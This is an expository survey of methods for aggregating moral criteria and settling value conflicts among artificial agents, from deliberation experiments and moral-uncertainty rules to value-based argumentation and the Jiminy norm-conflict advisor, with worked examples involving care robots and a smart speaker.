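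It rose by 0.101 on average. The largest increase, from 0.515 to 0.803, was on whether towns around New Haven should share property tax revenue. The average increase was 0.134 on the ten issues that had received little or moderate public attention, but there was practically no change (−0.006) on the three prominent ones, such as whether Australia should become a republic. List and colleagues suggest that people had already discussed those three issues a good deal.

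Agreement about the best option fell on nine of the thirteen issues, so it did not cause the increases. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) likewise found that opinions in deliberating groups moved closer together on some issues and further apart on others, based on two online polls covering 32 countries.

Learning seems to matter, since participants who did well on factual questions at the end showed an average increase in single-peakedness of 0.147, against 0.052 for the rest. These groups weren't randomly assigned, so they may have differed in other ways. An experiment within the New Haven poll gives better evidence that discussion caused the change. Half the participants discussed revenue sharing first, and half discussed the local airport first. In both halves, preferences about revenue sharing became more single-peaked largely or entirely around the time the group discussed it.

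List and colleagues found movement towards a pattern that makes cycles less likely, but the polls don't show deliberation removing a cycle. All thirteen issues already had a Condorcet winner before the discussions began, although the winner changed on eight of them.

Computer simulations let researchers start with groups in which cycles are more common. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, Rad and Roy (2021) found that simulated deliberation usually moves groups towards single-plateaued preferences. These are a version of single-peaked preferences in which a voter can have several tied favourites next to one another on the line. But when agents were strongly biased towards their own opinions, deliberation tended to create incoherent group preferences instead of removing them.

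In *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, Rad, Braun and Roy describe a version of this model in which between 3 and 99 agents start with random rankings of three options. The agents take turns to announce their rankings, and after each announcement the others move towards it by a distance that depends on the weight they give the speaker. The order of speaking mattered a great deal. In groups of 26 or more, the first speaker's initial ranking was the closest to the final group ranking, or tied for closest, in 35–37% of runs. The figure was about 8% for agents that neither spoke first nor carried the most weight. Groups that moved further towards single-plateaued preferences also tended to show more bias towards the first speaker, so the coherence of the result may be partly due to who happened to speak first.

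These agents exchange rankings but no reasons, so Sahrani (2025) argues in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation* that Rad and Roy's model doesn't capture meta-agreement. In his own model, agents also discuss where each option stands on several policy dimensions, and he reports that this can reduce cycles. According to *Borda Aggregation Dynamics of Preference Orderings on Networks* (2026), single-peakedness may even disappear when agents move their strict rankings closer to another agent's by swapping neighbouring options. For instance, the utilitarian agent could move from T1, T3, T2 towards the maximin ranking by first swapping its last two theories, which would put T3 last.

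Sahrani also summarises the philosophical objection that meta-agreement requires several kinds of unanimity. Everyone must settle on the same single dimension, understand it in the same way and agree where each option belongs on it. In the tax example, an agent might accept that the total and the minimum both matter but also think that tax evaders don't deserve an amnesty. It could then reasonably rank T3 last, however clearly it understood the other two considerations.

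### Methods from moral uncertainty

Arrow's theorem covers methods that use only rankings, so another way around it is to use the criteria's scores as well. Philosophers have developed such methods for moral uncertainty, when a person isn't sure which moral theory is right. Moore and colleagues observe that the mathematics is the same whether the disagreement is between groups or within one person. A society can treat the share of agents who favour a criterion as its credence, or degree of confidence, in that criterion.

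The best-known method is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. If pⱼ is the credence in criterion j, and Cⱼ(T) is how good theory T is according to that criterion, we choose the theory with the highest

p₁C₁(T) + p₂C₂(T) + … + pₘCₘ(T).

An agent that is unsure which moral criterion is correct can weight each criterion's score for an action by its credence in that criterion, then choose the action with the highest total. This is the usual expected-value rule for decisions under uncertainty, with moral criteria in place of possible states of the world. With two criteria, the total is a weighted average, and the weight represents how confident the agent is in one criterion over the other. The agent still needs a way to compare the two criteria's scales.

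Suppose the credence is 60% in the utilitarian criterion and 40% in maximin. If we measure the first by total utility and the second by the lowest utility, T1 has an expected choiceworthiness of 4.8, T3 has 4.6 and T2 has 4.4. If we use average utility instead of the total, T2 has 2.0, T3 has 1.8 and T1 has 1.6. The order reverses even though the utilitarian ranking and the credences stay the same, because neither criterion determines how much of one score is worth a unit of the other.

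Rescaling each criterion to run from 0 to 1, as a society might do with agents' reported utilities, is a common suggestion, but it makes the result depend on which options are available. With credences of 55% and 45% in the two criteria, T1 wins among the three proposals with 0.55, against 0.50 for T3 and 0.45 for T2. Adding T0, which ranks first on neither criterion, changes the scores to 0.55 for T1, 0.59 for T3 and 0.63 for T2, so T2 wins instead.

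Without rescaling, a criterion with enormous numbers can dominate the result even if hardly anyone believes in it. Moore and colleagues call this problem fanaticism. Suppose we are 99% confident in the utilitarian criterion and give 1% to a view that assigns −1,000 to any theory that punishes tax evaders and 0 to any other. That lowers the expected choiceworthiness of T1 and T2 by 10 each, so the amnesty wins easily.

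Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's parliamentary model avoids comparing scores across theories. We imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to our credence in it, and the delegates bargain and then vote. Under plain majority rule, a theory with 51% of the seats could win every vote. Bostrom therefore suggested that delegates should bargain as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, so that a minority's votes are worth bargaining for.

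If 60 utilitarian and 40 maximin delegates failed to agree, a lottery would pick T1 with a 60% chance and T2 with a 40% chance, giving an average total of 7.2 and an average minimum of 0.8. T3 offers a total of 7 and a minimum of 1, so the maximin delegates would accept it but the utilitarian delegates would refuse. No division of the seats makes both sides prefer T3 to the lottery, because T3 lies exactly halfway between the other two theories on both measures. The delegates can gain from bargaining only if they also vote on other issues. For example, the utilitarians might give way on tax in return for support on a matter where more total utility is at stake.

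We could also apply the Nash product to the theories themselves, treating each as a party to the bargain. According to Moore and colleagues, Toby Newberry and Ord think the Nash product has many of the virtues of their parliamentary approach. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt prefer the sum and object to the product's conservatism.

### What people regard as the best compromise

Philosophers in this debate often defend a method by appealing to intuitions about a few chosen cases. Moore and colleagues instead generated cases systematically and asked people about them. Participants imagined that their local health department wanted advice on three proposals that would affect three equally large groups. The proposals cut waiting times, travel times or costs, or added years of life, and participants had to pick the "best compromise". In one scenario, the options reduced the cost of a medical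 visit by these amounts:

| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum favours the second proposal, while the Nash product favours the third. The main experiment used only the values 1, 51 and 101, and the two rules disagreed in only 162 of the 19,657 scenarios these values allow. When outcomes could take any whole value from 1 to 101, the rules disagreed about 17% of the time.

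Moore and colleagues had 102 participants in each of four conditions. One group saw a chart whose largest area marked the utilitarian choice, another saw a chart whose largest volume marked the Nash choice, a third saw both charts, and a fourth saw only numbers. Each group gave 216 answers to scenarios where the two rules led to different choices. In each group with charts, 145 to 165 of these answers favoured the Nash product and 24 to 38 favoured the utilitarian sum. In the numbers-only group, 116 favoured the Nash product and 37 favoured the sum. Even the people who saw only the area chart mostly chose the Nash option, so the charts don't explain the preference.

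But people may have found the numbers hard to follow. When both rules favoured the same proposal, participants without charts picked it in only 56 of 132 answers (42%), where guessing would give 33%. Participants with charts picked it in 64–76% of answers.

The main experiment is also narrower than its 162 scenarios suggest. With three equal groups and the values 1, 51 and 101, an option can have a strictly larger sum and a smaller product than its rival only if it gives two groups 101 and the third group 1, while the rival gives all three 51. The Nash choice is then also the maximin choice and the equal one, so someone who just likes equal shares would answer the same way as someone who cares about products. The wording may also have favored the Nash choice, since a "best compromise" suggests something every group can accept.

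Moore and colleagues found the same trend with the wider range of values, and their participants preferred the Nash choice to the maximin choice where the two differed. They also cite earlier experiments by Justin Bruner and by Norman Frohlich and colleagues, in which people preferred maximising the total to maximising the minimum. These results suggest that many people's judgements lie between the two extremes. The tax example would make a sharper test, because the three rules each pick a different theory, even if we add 1 to every utility so that T1 no longer has a zero.

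The same study tested language models on the scenarios, using written descriptions of the calculations instead of charts. A 2023 version of GPT-4 favoured the Nash product over the sum even more strongly than people did. When both rules favoured the same proposal, GPT-4 picked it significantly more often than chance in every condition for the scenarios with a wider range of values, but in the main set it did so only if the prompt described how to calculate the Nash product. Smaller models answered closer to chance. These models are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

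Moore and colleagues also checked how often the choice of rule would matter in existing datasets. In Value Kaleidoscope, which lists the values that support or oppose an action, the sum and the product gave different answers in 1,521 of 98,694 cases (about 1.5%). Such cases would still arise often in an automated system that makes millions of decisions.

### Arguing for a criterion

Even if nearly everyone preferred the Nash product, that might not justify using it. Lumer (2014), in *Ethical Arguments For Moral Principles*, thinks that appealing to our own intuitions begs the question. Intuitions result from a long process of upbringing and culture, and new information may change them.

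He also explains why the problem recurs. To argue that one policy is morally better than another, we estimate how good each is for everyone affected and then combine these values by a utilitarian, egalitarian or other criterion. Once we have the criterion, the last step is deduction, so an argument of this kind can't support the criterion it uses. In the tax example, the utilitarian criterion comes out best if we judge the three criteria by the total utility of the theories they select, maximin if we judge them by the lowest utility, and the Nash product if we judge them by the product of the utilities.

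Lumer proposes starting from the function of morality. He sets three conditions for a good justification of a moral principle: it must give a prudent person who accepts it some motivation to follow the principle, that motivation must survive any further true information the person acquires, and the principle must fulfil the function of morality. Arguments that derive morality directly from the benefits of cooperation can meet the first two conditions, but he rejects them because they leave the most vulnerable people unprotected when they have nothing to offer in return.

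Lumer hypothesizes that the function of a socially binding morality is to provide a shared standard for judging policies, planning projects and settling conflicts of interest. People's interests differ, but parts of what they value may coincide. If Clara is going to have a severe headache, Adam and Bert may both expect to feel compassion for her, and both would rather avoid that feeling. His moral value function adds up the parts of well-informed preferences that nearly everyone shares. Psychologists and decision theorists would have to find out what those parts are.

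This argument avoids the most obvious circularity because it doesn't assume the utilitarian criterion or maximin. But it does assume a view of what morality is for, and someone who thinks morality is mainly for protecting individuals from the majority could reject that view and reach a different criterion. The approach is also harder to apply to software, because Lumer relies on compassion and respect, which he thinks almost all people feel but which programs may lack. Designers could give their programs a shared concern for others, but they would first have to decide how much it should favour the worst off.

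## Arguing from values that agents rank differently

Agents can agree on an action even if they never settle on a moral criterion. One may care most about a person's safety and another about her privacy, yet both may conclude that they should call a doctor. The computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon developed value-based argumentation as a way to find such agreements. It extends Dung's argumentation frameworks by adding the value that each argument promotes, and each agent may rank the values in its own way.

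Bench-Capon points out in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* that in many practical disagreements, nobody can prove either side wrong. The purpose of argument is then to persuade, and an argument's strength depends on the social values it advances. He takes this idea from the philosopher Chaïm Perelman.

### Attacks that succeed for some audiences

This approach adds to Dung's framework a set of values and a function that assigns one of them to each argument. An audience is an agent or group with its own ranking of the values. If argument X attacks argument Y, the attack succeeds for an audience unless that audience ranks Y's value above X's. To find out which arguments an audience accepts, we delete the attacks that fail for it and evaluate the remaining framework in the usual way.

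If an audience ranks all the values without ties, and no arguments with the same value attack one another in a circle, the audience reaches exactly one verdict on every argument. A successful attack never runs from a lower-ranked value to a higher-ranked one, so a circle of successful attacks would have to stay within a single value, which the second condition rules out. Without circles, the grounded extension leaves no argument undecided. Two arguments that promote different values can therefore attack each other without both being left undecided.

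An argument is objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it, however it ranks the values, and subjectively acceptable if at least one audience does. Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* presents the existence of objectively acceptable arguments as its key result. An argument can be objectively acceptable in this sense without being true.

Suppose a care-home resident has hit her head in a fall, and two robots exchange these arguments:

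| Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| P: We should tell her daughter, who can get help. | safety | none |
| Q: We should not tell her daughter, because the report would reveal medical details. | privacy | P |
| R: The report can leave out the medical details. | privacy | Q |
| S: Leaving them out is dangerous, because the daughter needs to know about the head injury. | safety | R |

If we ignore the values, the robots should stay silent. Nothing attacks S, so S defeats R. Q then stands and defeats P.

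For a robot that ranks privacy first, S's attack on R fails, so R defeats Q, and no other argument attacks P. For a robot that ranks safety first, S defeats R and Q is accepted, but Q's attack on P fails because safety outranks privacy. Both robots therefore accept P and tell the daughter. They still disagree about R, so they have not settled how much the report should include.

The robot that ranks safety first accepts both P, a reason to speak, and Q, a reason to stay silent. Nobody has answered Q, but it is weaker than P. In *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon deal with such cases by having the agent act only on accepted arguments that have not failed in an attack on another argument. Q's attack on P failed, so the robot acts on P.

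A new argument can end the agreement. If a third robot points out that the resident wants to keep the fall itself secret from her family, this argument promotes privacy and attacks P. No argument attacks the new one, so the robot that ranks privacy first now rejects P, while the other still accepts P.

Agreement is also harder to find when there are more values to rank. Three values have six possible rankings, and ten have more than three million. In an example from *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (2011) with six arguments and three values, each argument is acceptable under at least one of the six rankings, but only two arguments are acceptable under all of them.

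### A scheme for arguing about actions

A framework evaluates arguments but does not generate them. For that, Atkinson and Bench-Capon use a scheme they adapted from the philosopher Douglas Walton. An argument for an action has five parts, which we can illustrate with argument P:

- **Circumstances:** the resident has hit her head.
- **Action:** the robot tells her daughter.
- **New circumstances:** the daughter knows about the fall.
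- **Goal:** the resident gets medical help.
- **Value:** safety.

Separating these parts makes it easier to locate a disagreement. Two agents may expect the same result but disagree about whether it is worth having, or share a value but disagree about whether the action promotes it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon list sixteen critical questions for challenging such an argument, including whether the circumstances are as described, whether the goal promotes the value, and whether there are other actions to consider. Each question can lead to an attack on the argument.

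Some of these attacks concern facts. Atkinson and Bench-Capon assign factual statements the value "truth", which every audience must rank first. An agent can choose what it finds desirable, but it cannot reject a fact just because it prefers a different value. This doesn't help when the agents lack the facts, which matters in Atkinson and Bench-Capon's main example.

### The diabetic and the insulin

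Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will die unless he gets some quickly. Carla, also a diabetic, has some in her house, which Hal does not have permission to enter. If he takes it, Carla will die unless she can replace it, either with her own money or with compensation from Hal. The legal philosopher Jules Coleman argued that Hal may take the insulin but should compensate Carla. George Christie objected that Hal's need would justify taking it even if he could not pay, since nobody should die because of poverty. Christie concluded that Hal has no duty to pay even when he can.

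Atkinson and Bench-Capon model the case with two values, life and freedom, and treat each person's life and freedom separately. A person loses freedom by running out of money. The main arguments are:

- Hal should take the insulin to save his own life.
- If Carla has no money, Hal should not take it, because she would die.
- Hal should take it and compensate Carla, so that she stays alive and keeps her money.
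- Hal should take it and Carla should buy more, so that she stays alive and Hal keeps his money.

There are thirteen arguments in all. Most of the others dispute who has money or object to one person having to spend it.

For the moral verdict, Atkinson and Bench-Capon use an audience that ranks life above freedom and treats Hal and Carla equally. The result depends on who has money:

| Who has money? | Should Hal take the insulin? | Should he compensate Carla? |
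|---|---|---|
| neither | no | he can't |
| only Carla | yes | he can't |
| only Hal | yes | yes |
| both | yes | either choice is acceptable |

The "no" in the first row depends on a modelling choice. The argument from Carla's life attacks the argument from Hal's life, but not vice versa. An attack between equally ranked values succeeds, so Carla's argument wins. If the arguments attacked each other, the equal ranking would leave the question open. That would fit better with Atkinson and Bench-Capon's account of legislation, in which an impartial lawmaker is indifferent about whether Hal or Carla survives.

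Other rankings lead to different answers. If Hal puts both his life and his freedom above Carla's life, he takes the insulin in every case and never pays. If he favours himself but still ranks Carla's life above his own freedom, he pays when she would otherwise die, but when both have money, he keeps his own and lets her buy the replacement.

### From the case to a norm

Hal knows whether he has money, but he doesn't know whether Carla does, so a rule for each row of the table would be too specific for him to use. He needs a rule that depends only on what he knows.

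If Hal has money, he can take the insulin and compensate Carla. Compensating her is required if she has no money and acceptable if she has some, so it is a safe choice either way. If he keeps his money, he risks putting his own freedom above her life.

If Hal has no money, either choice could be a mistake. Taking the insulin is right if Carla can replace it and wrong, in this model, if she can't. If he leaves it, he may die only to save her the cost of buying more. Atkinson and Bench-Capon call taking it morally excusable, because it would be too demanding to expect Hal to put Carla's freedom above his own life. He may also leave it.

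The reasoning leads to the general norm that a person in Hal's position who can pay should take the insulin and compensate the owner, while a person who can't pay may take it but has no duty to. Atkinson and Bench-Capon follow the philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought that people should reason carefully about hard cases and then keep the answer in a form simple and general enough to use again. On this view, moral norms result from serious moral reasoning instead of being its starting point.

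Turning the norm into a law is harder. Suppose a law permits people in Hal's position to take the insulin but requires them to compensate the owner if they can. As long as Hal takes it, the outcome is among the best available in every row of the table. But when both people have money, the law favours Carla by making Hal lose his. Atkinson and Bench-Capon consider four possible laws and find none that is both even-handed and desirable in every situation. A legislature might still accept some bias towards Carla to stop a selfish Hal from letting her die. Atkinson and Bench-Capon regard this as a political decision about how far to trust people with the choice.

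### When to break a norm

A norm that works in familiar cases can fail in a new one. Bench-Capon and Modgil, in *When and How to Violate Norms*, discuss a park that uses bollards to keep vehicles out. The rule protects visitors, but if somebody has a heart attack in the park, the bollards also keep out the ambulance. Replacing the bollards with a fine would make entry possible but would discourage drivers even when they ought to break the rule. Bench-Capon and Modgil conclude that agents need to reason about the values that norms serve. An agent could then break a norm when following it would damage those values or more important ones.

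The main example concerns the British rule to drive on the left. A car approaches a stationary obstacle in its lane while another car is coming the other way, and both can stop safely. The relevant values are each driver's progress and safety and the safety of pedestrians.

| Action of the first car | Result |
|---|---|
| continue or slow down | It hits the obstacle and loses both progress and safety. |
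| stop | It loses progress. |
| change lane, and the oncoming car stops | The oncoming car loses progress. |
| change lane, and the oncoming car continues or slows down | The cars collide, and both lose progress and safety. |
| mount the pavement | It may hit pedestrians. |

The first car loses at least its progress by obeying the rule, so breaking it is worth considering. When another car is approaching, a driver who cares most about safety will stop. If the opposite lane is empty, changing lane has no downside for anyone, so the driver should break the rule. The same reasoning favours changing lane over mounting the pavement, which would also get the car past the obstacle but could hurt somebody.

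Bench-Capon and Modgil argue that adding an exception for obstacles to the rule is not enough, because nobody can list every exception in advance, so an agent must be able to work out new ones. To do this, it still has to recognise what is happening and which values each action affects. For example, an agent that has no concept of a heart attack will not work out that it should let the ambulance in.

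A further problem is that the first driver can't be sure the oncoming car will stop. If safety always outranks progress, even a tiny chance of a collision rules out changing lanes. Strict maximin would similarly stop Harsanyi's pedestrian from ever crossing a street. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest either arguing about how the other driver will behave or calculating expected values. The calculation would need numbers for both the risks and the values, which a ranking does not supply.

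### Which rankings are acceptable?

An agent that may break norms for the sake of its values could excuse almost anything if it ranked those values badly enough. Bench-Capon and Modgil therefore take a test from the insulin paper, under which an agent must not rank its own lesser values above more important values of others. Hal fails this test if he puts his money above Carla's life, but the test allows him some partiality, since he may favour his own life over hers and his own money over hers.

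The result also depends on how we describe an action. In the fable of the ant and the grasshopper, the ant works all summer while the grasshopper sings, and in winter the grasshopper begs for food. If the ant refuses because it wants to enjoy the food itself, it puts its own pleasure above the grasshopper's life and fails the test. In *Norms and Value Based Reasoning* (Bench-Capon and Modgil, 2017), the ant can also refuse for the sake of justice, because the grasshopper chose not to work and now wants to live off someone who did. A society that ranks justice above the grasshopper's life can then forbid giving food to idlers, while one that ranks mercy above justice might allow it once.

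The grasshopper starves whichever way the refusal is described, so the test rules out little unless agents also agree on which values an action promotes. Bench-Capon and Modgil also show how a value they call deference would give powerless people a reason to accept a feudal society. This may help explain why such societies lasted, but the same method could make almost any unequal arrangement look acceptable to people who had learned values that support it.

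Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest that agents could infer acceptable rankings of values from court decisions and from stories with a moral, such as fables. However, a society's courts and stories may share its prejudices. Bench-Capon and Modgil mention that Victorian England sent people to penal colonies for stealing food. They also acknowledge that several rankings may be acceptable, and warn that giving every agent the same one would impose the designer's view of morality.

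Different moral theories can also support the same norm. In *Value-Based Reasoning and Norms*, Bench-Capon considers a norm requiring everyone in the fable to work in summer. A consequentialist can support it because idleness leads to starvation or encourages people to live off others. A Kantian can support it because nobody could will that everyone should play, and a virtue ethicist because a virtuous agent puts life above pleasure. They may still disagree about what to do when someone breaks the norm. Bench-Capon thinks letting the grasshopper starve would be hard to justify on consequentialist grounds.

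### Rankings compared with utilities

Agents that rank values don't need to decide how many units of privacy are worth one unit of safety. An agent can still lie about its ranking, but it can't get its way by tripling its reported utilities. Bench-Capon and Modgil add a practical objection: if utilities replaced values, agents would have to do an explicit utilitarian calculation for every moral decision.

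Ranking values still requires interpersonal comparisons. Someone who says that Hal's life matters more than Carla's freedom is comparing the interests of two people. The audience has to rank these interests by importance, but it doesn't have to say how much more important one is than the other.

The size of a gain or loss therefore cannot affect the result. In the tax example, theory T1 raises the low-income agent's utility by 5 and lowers everyone else's by 1. An audience that ranks the property of the well-paid above the welfare of the poor would reject T1 even if the gain were 500. The number of people affected may also make no difference. If Carla's insulin could keep two people alive, the argument for leaving it would still promote life, and an audience that ranks all lives equally could not count the second person.

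The basic framework, as *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) defines it, allows each argument only one value. When an action affects several values, Bench-Capon and Modgil use only the one that the audience ranks highest. They leave degrees of promotion (how far an action advances a value) to future work. Atkinson and Bench-Capon also set aside goods that belong to no single person, such as equality.

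The other main loss is that the agents are no longer guaranteed to reach a decision. Suppose the robots in the care home had only two arguments, one for telling the daughter and one for staying silent, each attacking the other. The robot that ranks safety first would tell her, and the one that ranks privacy first would not. Both would have reasoned correctly from their own rankings, and the framework has no further step to resolve the disagreement. In a moral dialogue, the choice function would at least have picked an option.

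The robots could argue about the ranking itself. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, for instance, rank life above freedom because nobody can exercise freedom without being alive. Modgil has extended argumentation frameworks so that an argument can attack an attack, which lets agents debate such reasons formally. But each side may have a reasonable defence of its ranking, in which case the agents need another procedure, such as a vote. A vote among three rankings of three values can produce the same kind of cycle as a vote among moral criteria.

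### Weights on the facts of a case

The 2025 framework of Baldi and colleagues is a compromise between rankings and utilities, since it puts weights on facts but not on ethical principles. In their example, a care robot brings medicine to a seriously ill patient, who refuses it. The principle of acting for the patient's good supports giving the medicine, and respect for autonomy supports not giving it. Without weights, there are two acceptable positions, one for each principle.

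Baldi and colleagues then set the risk of physical harm at 7 out of 10 and the strength of the refusal at 9. The attack on each principle relies on both facts, so it has the strength of the weaker one, 7. A user who ignores both attacks can keep both principles. But this position supports both giving the medicine and not giving it, so the user still has to choose. Not giving the medicine has a weight of 9 and giving it has a weight of 7, which Baldi and colleagues read as a slight recommendation to respect the refusal. A human operator may override this recommendation.

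Comparing 9 with 7 puts danger and reluctance on a common scale, which rankings were meant to avoid. One point of risk counts as much as one point of reluctance, which in effect gives the principles behind them equal weight. The patient's reduced mental capacity factors into the risk rating but doesn't lower the weight of the refusal, even though a refusal normally carries less authority if the patient can't understand the decision.

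The recommendation is also sensitive to small changes in the numbers. Baldi and colleagues assume the risk of 7 for a patient with an illness rated 9 out of 10 for severity and a loss of mental capacity rated 8. Earlier in the paper, they report that an existing risk-assessment system gives a patient with those two ratings a risk of 95%. With that figure, the weights would be 9.5 for giving the medicine and 9 for not giving it, which would reverse the recommendation.

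## Settling conflicts between the norms of different stakeholders

Value-based argumentation can leave two agents with opposite conclusions. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) describes a software component that can settle such conflicts. It recommends what a device should do when the norms of its manufacturer, its users and the law conflict. The component tries two other methods before deciding whose norms take precedence.

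These stakeholders can't hold a discussion every time the device has to act, so the advisor stores a model of each one, called an avatar, which consists of norms the stakeholder supplied in advance. Stakeholders need not share a moral theory or explain how they arrived at their norms. But the advisor intervenes only when the facts match the conditions of at least one stored norm, so if the device is about to cause a kind of harm that nobody foresaw, it follows its ordinary program.

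An earlier version, in *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019), settled conflicts by ranking values. In its example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana and has to decide whether to alert the police. With legality ranked first, one way of comparing sets of values favoured alerting the police, while another left the two options tied. The 2023 version ranks stakeholders instead of values, and only by rules that depend on the situation, because people may never agree on a fixed order.

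### How norms become arguments

Each stakeholder can supply three kinds of norm:

- A **regulative norm** creates an obligation, such as a duty to keep what a client says confidential.
- A **permissive norm** creates an exception, such as permission to break confidentiality if the client is a danger to others.
- A **constitutive norm** says what counts as what. For example, a signature on a document that states the terms counts as a contract.

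An argument starts from facts that all the stakeholders accept. It can apply any number of constitutive norms to those facts, and then at most one regulative or permissive norm. The advisor never infers a fact from an obligation, because a company that ought to register in Norway may not have done so.

All stakeholders share a list of which statements conflict with which. As before, an argument can attack another at any step, but a conflict may be one-sided, so that X conflicts with Y but Y does not conflict with X. Arguments for facts and constitutive conclusions outrank those for obligations. Arguments for permissions do too, because permissions are meant as exceptions. Obligations all start with equal rank. If a weaker argument attacks a stronger one, the attack is reversed and counts against the weaker argument.

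In their example, Liao and colleagues use preferred extensions, which are complete extensions that are not part of a larger complete extension. A graph can have several, and each is a set of arguments that one could accept together. If incompatible obligations appear in these sets, there is a moral dilemma. Otherwise, the advisor recommends every obligation that appears in at least one set.

### The smart speaker

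The example concerns a smart speaker that records conversations at home and comes across signs of a grave threat to society. Its manufacturer is registered in Norway. The stakeholders' norms lead to these arguments:

| Argument | Whose norm? | Fact | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | the law | The manufacturer made the speaker. | The speaker must comply with the law. |
| Privacy | the user | The speaker collects data. | It must protect its users' privacy. |
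| Report | the user | The data reveal a grave threat. | It must report the threat to the authorities. |
| Collect | the manufacturer | The data reveal a grave threat. | It must collect data without users' explicit permission. |
| Business | the manufacturer | The manufacturer is registered in Norway. | The manufacturer does business in Norway. |

Business is a constitutive conclusion that nothing attacks, so we can leave it out of the accepted sets below.

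The advisor first looks at each stakeholder separately. Among the user's norms, protecting privacy conflicts with reporting what the speaker has heard. The list of conflicts does not include the reverse, so the attack runs only from Privacy to Report, and the user's accepted set contains only Privacy. The law's set contains Comply, and the manufacturer's contains Collect. Any two of these three obligations are incompatible, so the advisor must resolve a dilemma.

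**Comparing the arguments.** The first method puts everyone's arguments into one graph, which adds attacks between stakeholders. Comply and Privacy attack each other, and so do Collect and Privacy. Collect also attacks Comply, but Comply does not attack Collect. (The paper's summary of the attacks omits the one from Privacy to Collect, although its results depend on it.)

There are now two accepted sets. One contains Collect and Report, because Collect defends Report against Privacy. The other contains only Privacy. Comply is in neither set, because the only argument that could defend it against Collect is Privacy, which also attacks Comply.

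This method has removed one option, but the advisor still can't choose between the other two. The grounded extension would not help because it would contain no obligations. Liao and colleagues mention such empty recommendations as a drawback of this extension.

**Combining the norms.** The second method pools the stakeholders' norms, so one argument can use norms from several stakeholders. For example, the law has a norm that companies doing business in Norway must comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. The law has no norm about what counts as doing business there, but the manufacturer has a norm that being registered in Norway counts. Together, these norms produce a new argument, which we can call GDPR: the manufacturer is registered in Norway, so it does business there and must comply with the GDPR.

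GDPR and Collect attack each other, so GDPR now defends Comply against Collect. Pooling the norms has made the dilemma worse, because there are now three accepted sets: {Comply, Report, GDPR}, {Collect, Report} and {Privacy, GDPR}.

Liao and colleagues also give a variant in which this method succeeds. They replace the law's GDPR norm with a permission not to protect privacy, again for companies doing business in Norway. They report that the permission defeats both Privacy and Collect, so the speaker should comply with the law and report the threat. The permission clearly defeats Privacy, but its attack on Collect does not follow from the conflicts they list, since a speaker can both leave privacy unprotected and collect data without permission. Without that attack, the dilemma would still disappear, but the speaker would have to report the threat and collect data without permission.

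**Applying precedence rules.** The third method uses rules that belong to the advisor instead of any stakeholder. In the example, there are three:

- If the device collects data, the law's norms take precedence over the manufacturer's.
- If there is a grave threat, the law's norms take precedence over the user's.
- If there is no such threat, the user's norms take precedence over the law's.

The first two apply here. Comply now outranks Privacy and Collect, so their attacks on it fail, and Collect's attack is reversed so that Comply attacks Collect. GDPR also outranks Collect, but for a different reason. The definition compares only the stakeholders that two arguments do not share. GDPR uses norms from the law and the manufacturer, while Collect uses only the manufacturer's, so Collect has no stakeholder left to compare. Read literally, the definition would favour GDPR even if a rule put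 the manufacturer above the law.

| Stage | Change to the graph | Accepted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Separate stakeholders | Privacy attacks Report. | {Comply}, {Privacy}, {Collect} |
| Comparing arguments | Adds attacks: Comply ↔ Privacy, Collect ↔ Privacy, Collect → Comply | {Collect, Report}, {Privacy} |
| Combining norms | Adds the argument GDPR and the attacks GDPR ↔ Collect | {Comply, Report, GDPR}, {Collect, Report}, {Privacy, GDPR} |
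| Applying precedence | Removes Privacy → Comply, Collect → Comply and Collect → GDPR; adds Comply → Collect | {Comply, Report, GDPR} |

A precedence rule is itself part of an argument, so the advisor has to avoid circular reasoning. It takes a candidate set, works out which precedence claims the set supports, and changes the attacks accordingly. It keeps the candidate only if the set is still acceptable after the change. Here, all three candidates support the same two precedence claims, and only {Comply, Report, GDPR} remains acceptable. The speaker should therefore comply with the law and the GDPR, and report the threat.

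### Changing the facts

We can test the third precedence rule with a case where the speaker knows that there is no threat. Report and Collect disappear, and the user's norms take precedence over the law's. Privacy therefore defeats Comply, so the advisor no longer recommends complying with the law. It recommends protecting privacy and complying with the GDPR.

This result comes from the list of conflicts, which treats legal compliance and privacy as incompatible in every situation. They are incompatible only if the law requires the speaker to disclose something. The GDPR is a law that protects personal data, so the recommendation in this case is hard to make sense of. A more precise list would make the conflict depend on what the law requires, but somebody would have to work that out in advance for each pair of norms.

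If the speaker can't determine whether there is a threat, neither of the rules about the user and the law applies, and the dilemma between Comply and Privacy remains. For unresolved dilemmas, Liao and colleagues suggest that the advisor either leave the device free to choose or pass on the obligations from as many of the accepted sets as can be combined without a dilemma.

The outcome depends as much on the one-sided conflicts as on the precedence rules. If Comply also attacked Collect, the first method would leave three accepted sets instead of two, and complying with the law would still be an option before anyone combined norms. Liao and colleagues do not explain why the attack runs only from Collect to Comply.

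### Explaining the recommendation

The graph also gives the advisor material for an explanation. Suppose a user asks why the speaker reported the threat instead of protecting their privacy. Following the attacks backwards, the advisor could answer:

1. One of your own norms says that a device should report a grave threat, and the speaker found one.
2. Your privacy norm was the only objection to reporting.
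3. The norm that the speaker must comply with the law defeated your privacy norm, because the law takes precedence over users when there is a grave threat.

This answer is contrastive, meaning it explains why the speaker did one thing rather than another. Liao and colleagues consider this important because people usually want to know why the alternative did not happen. They also argue that most people find such answers easier to follow than a formal proof about the system's behaviour.

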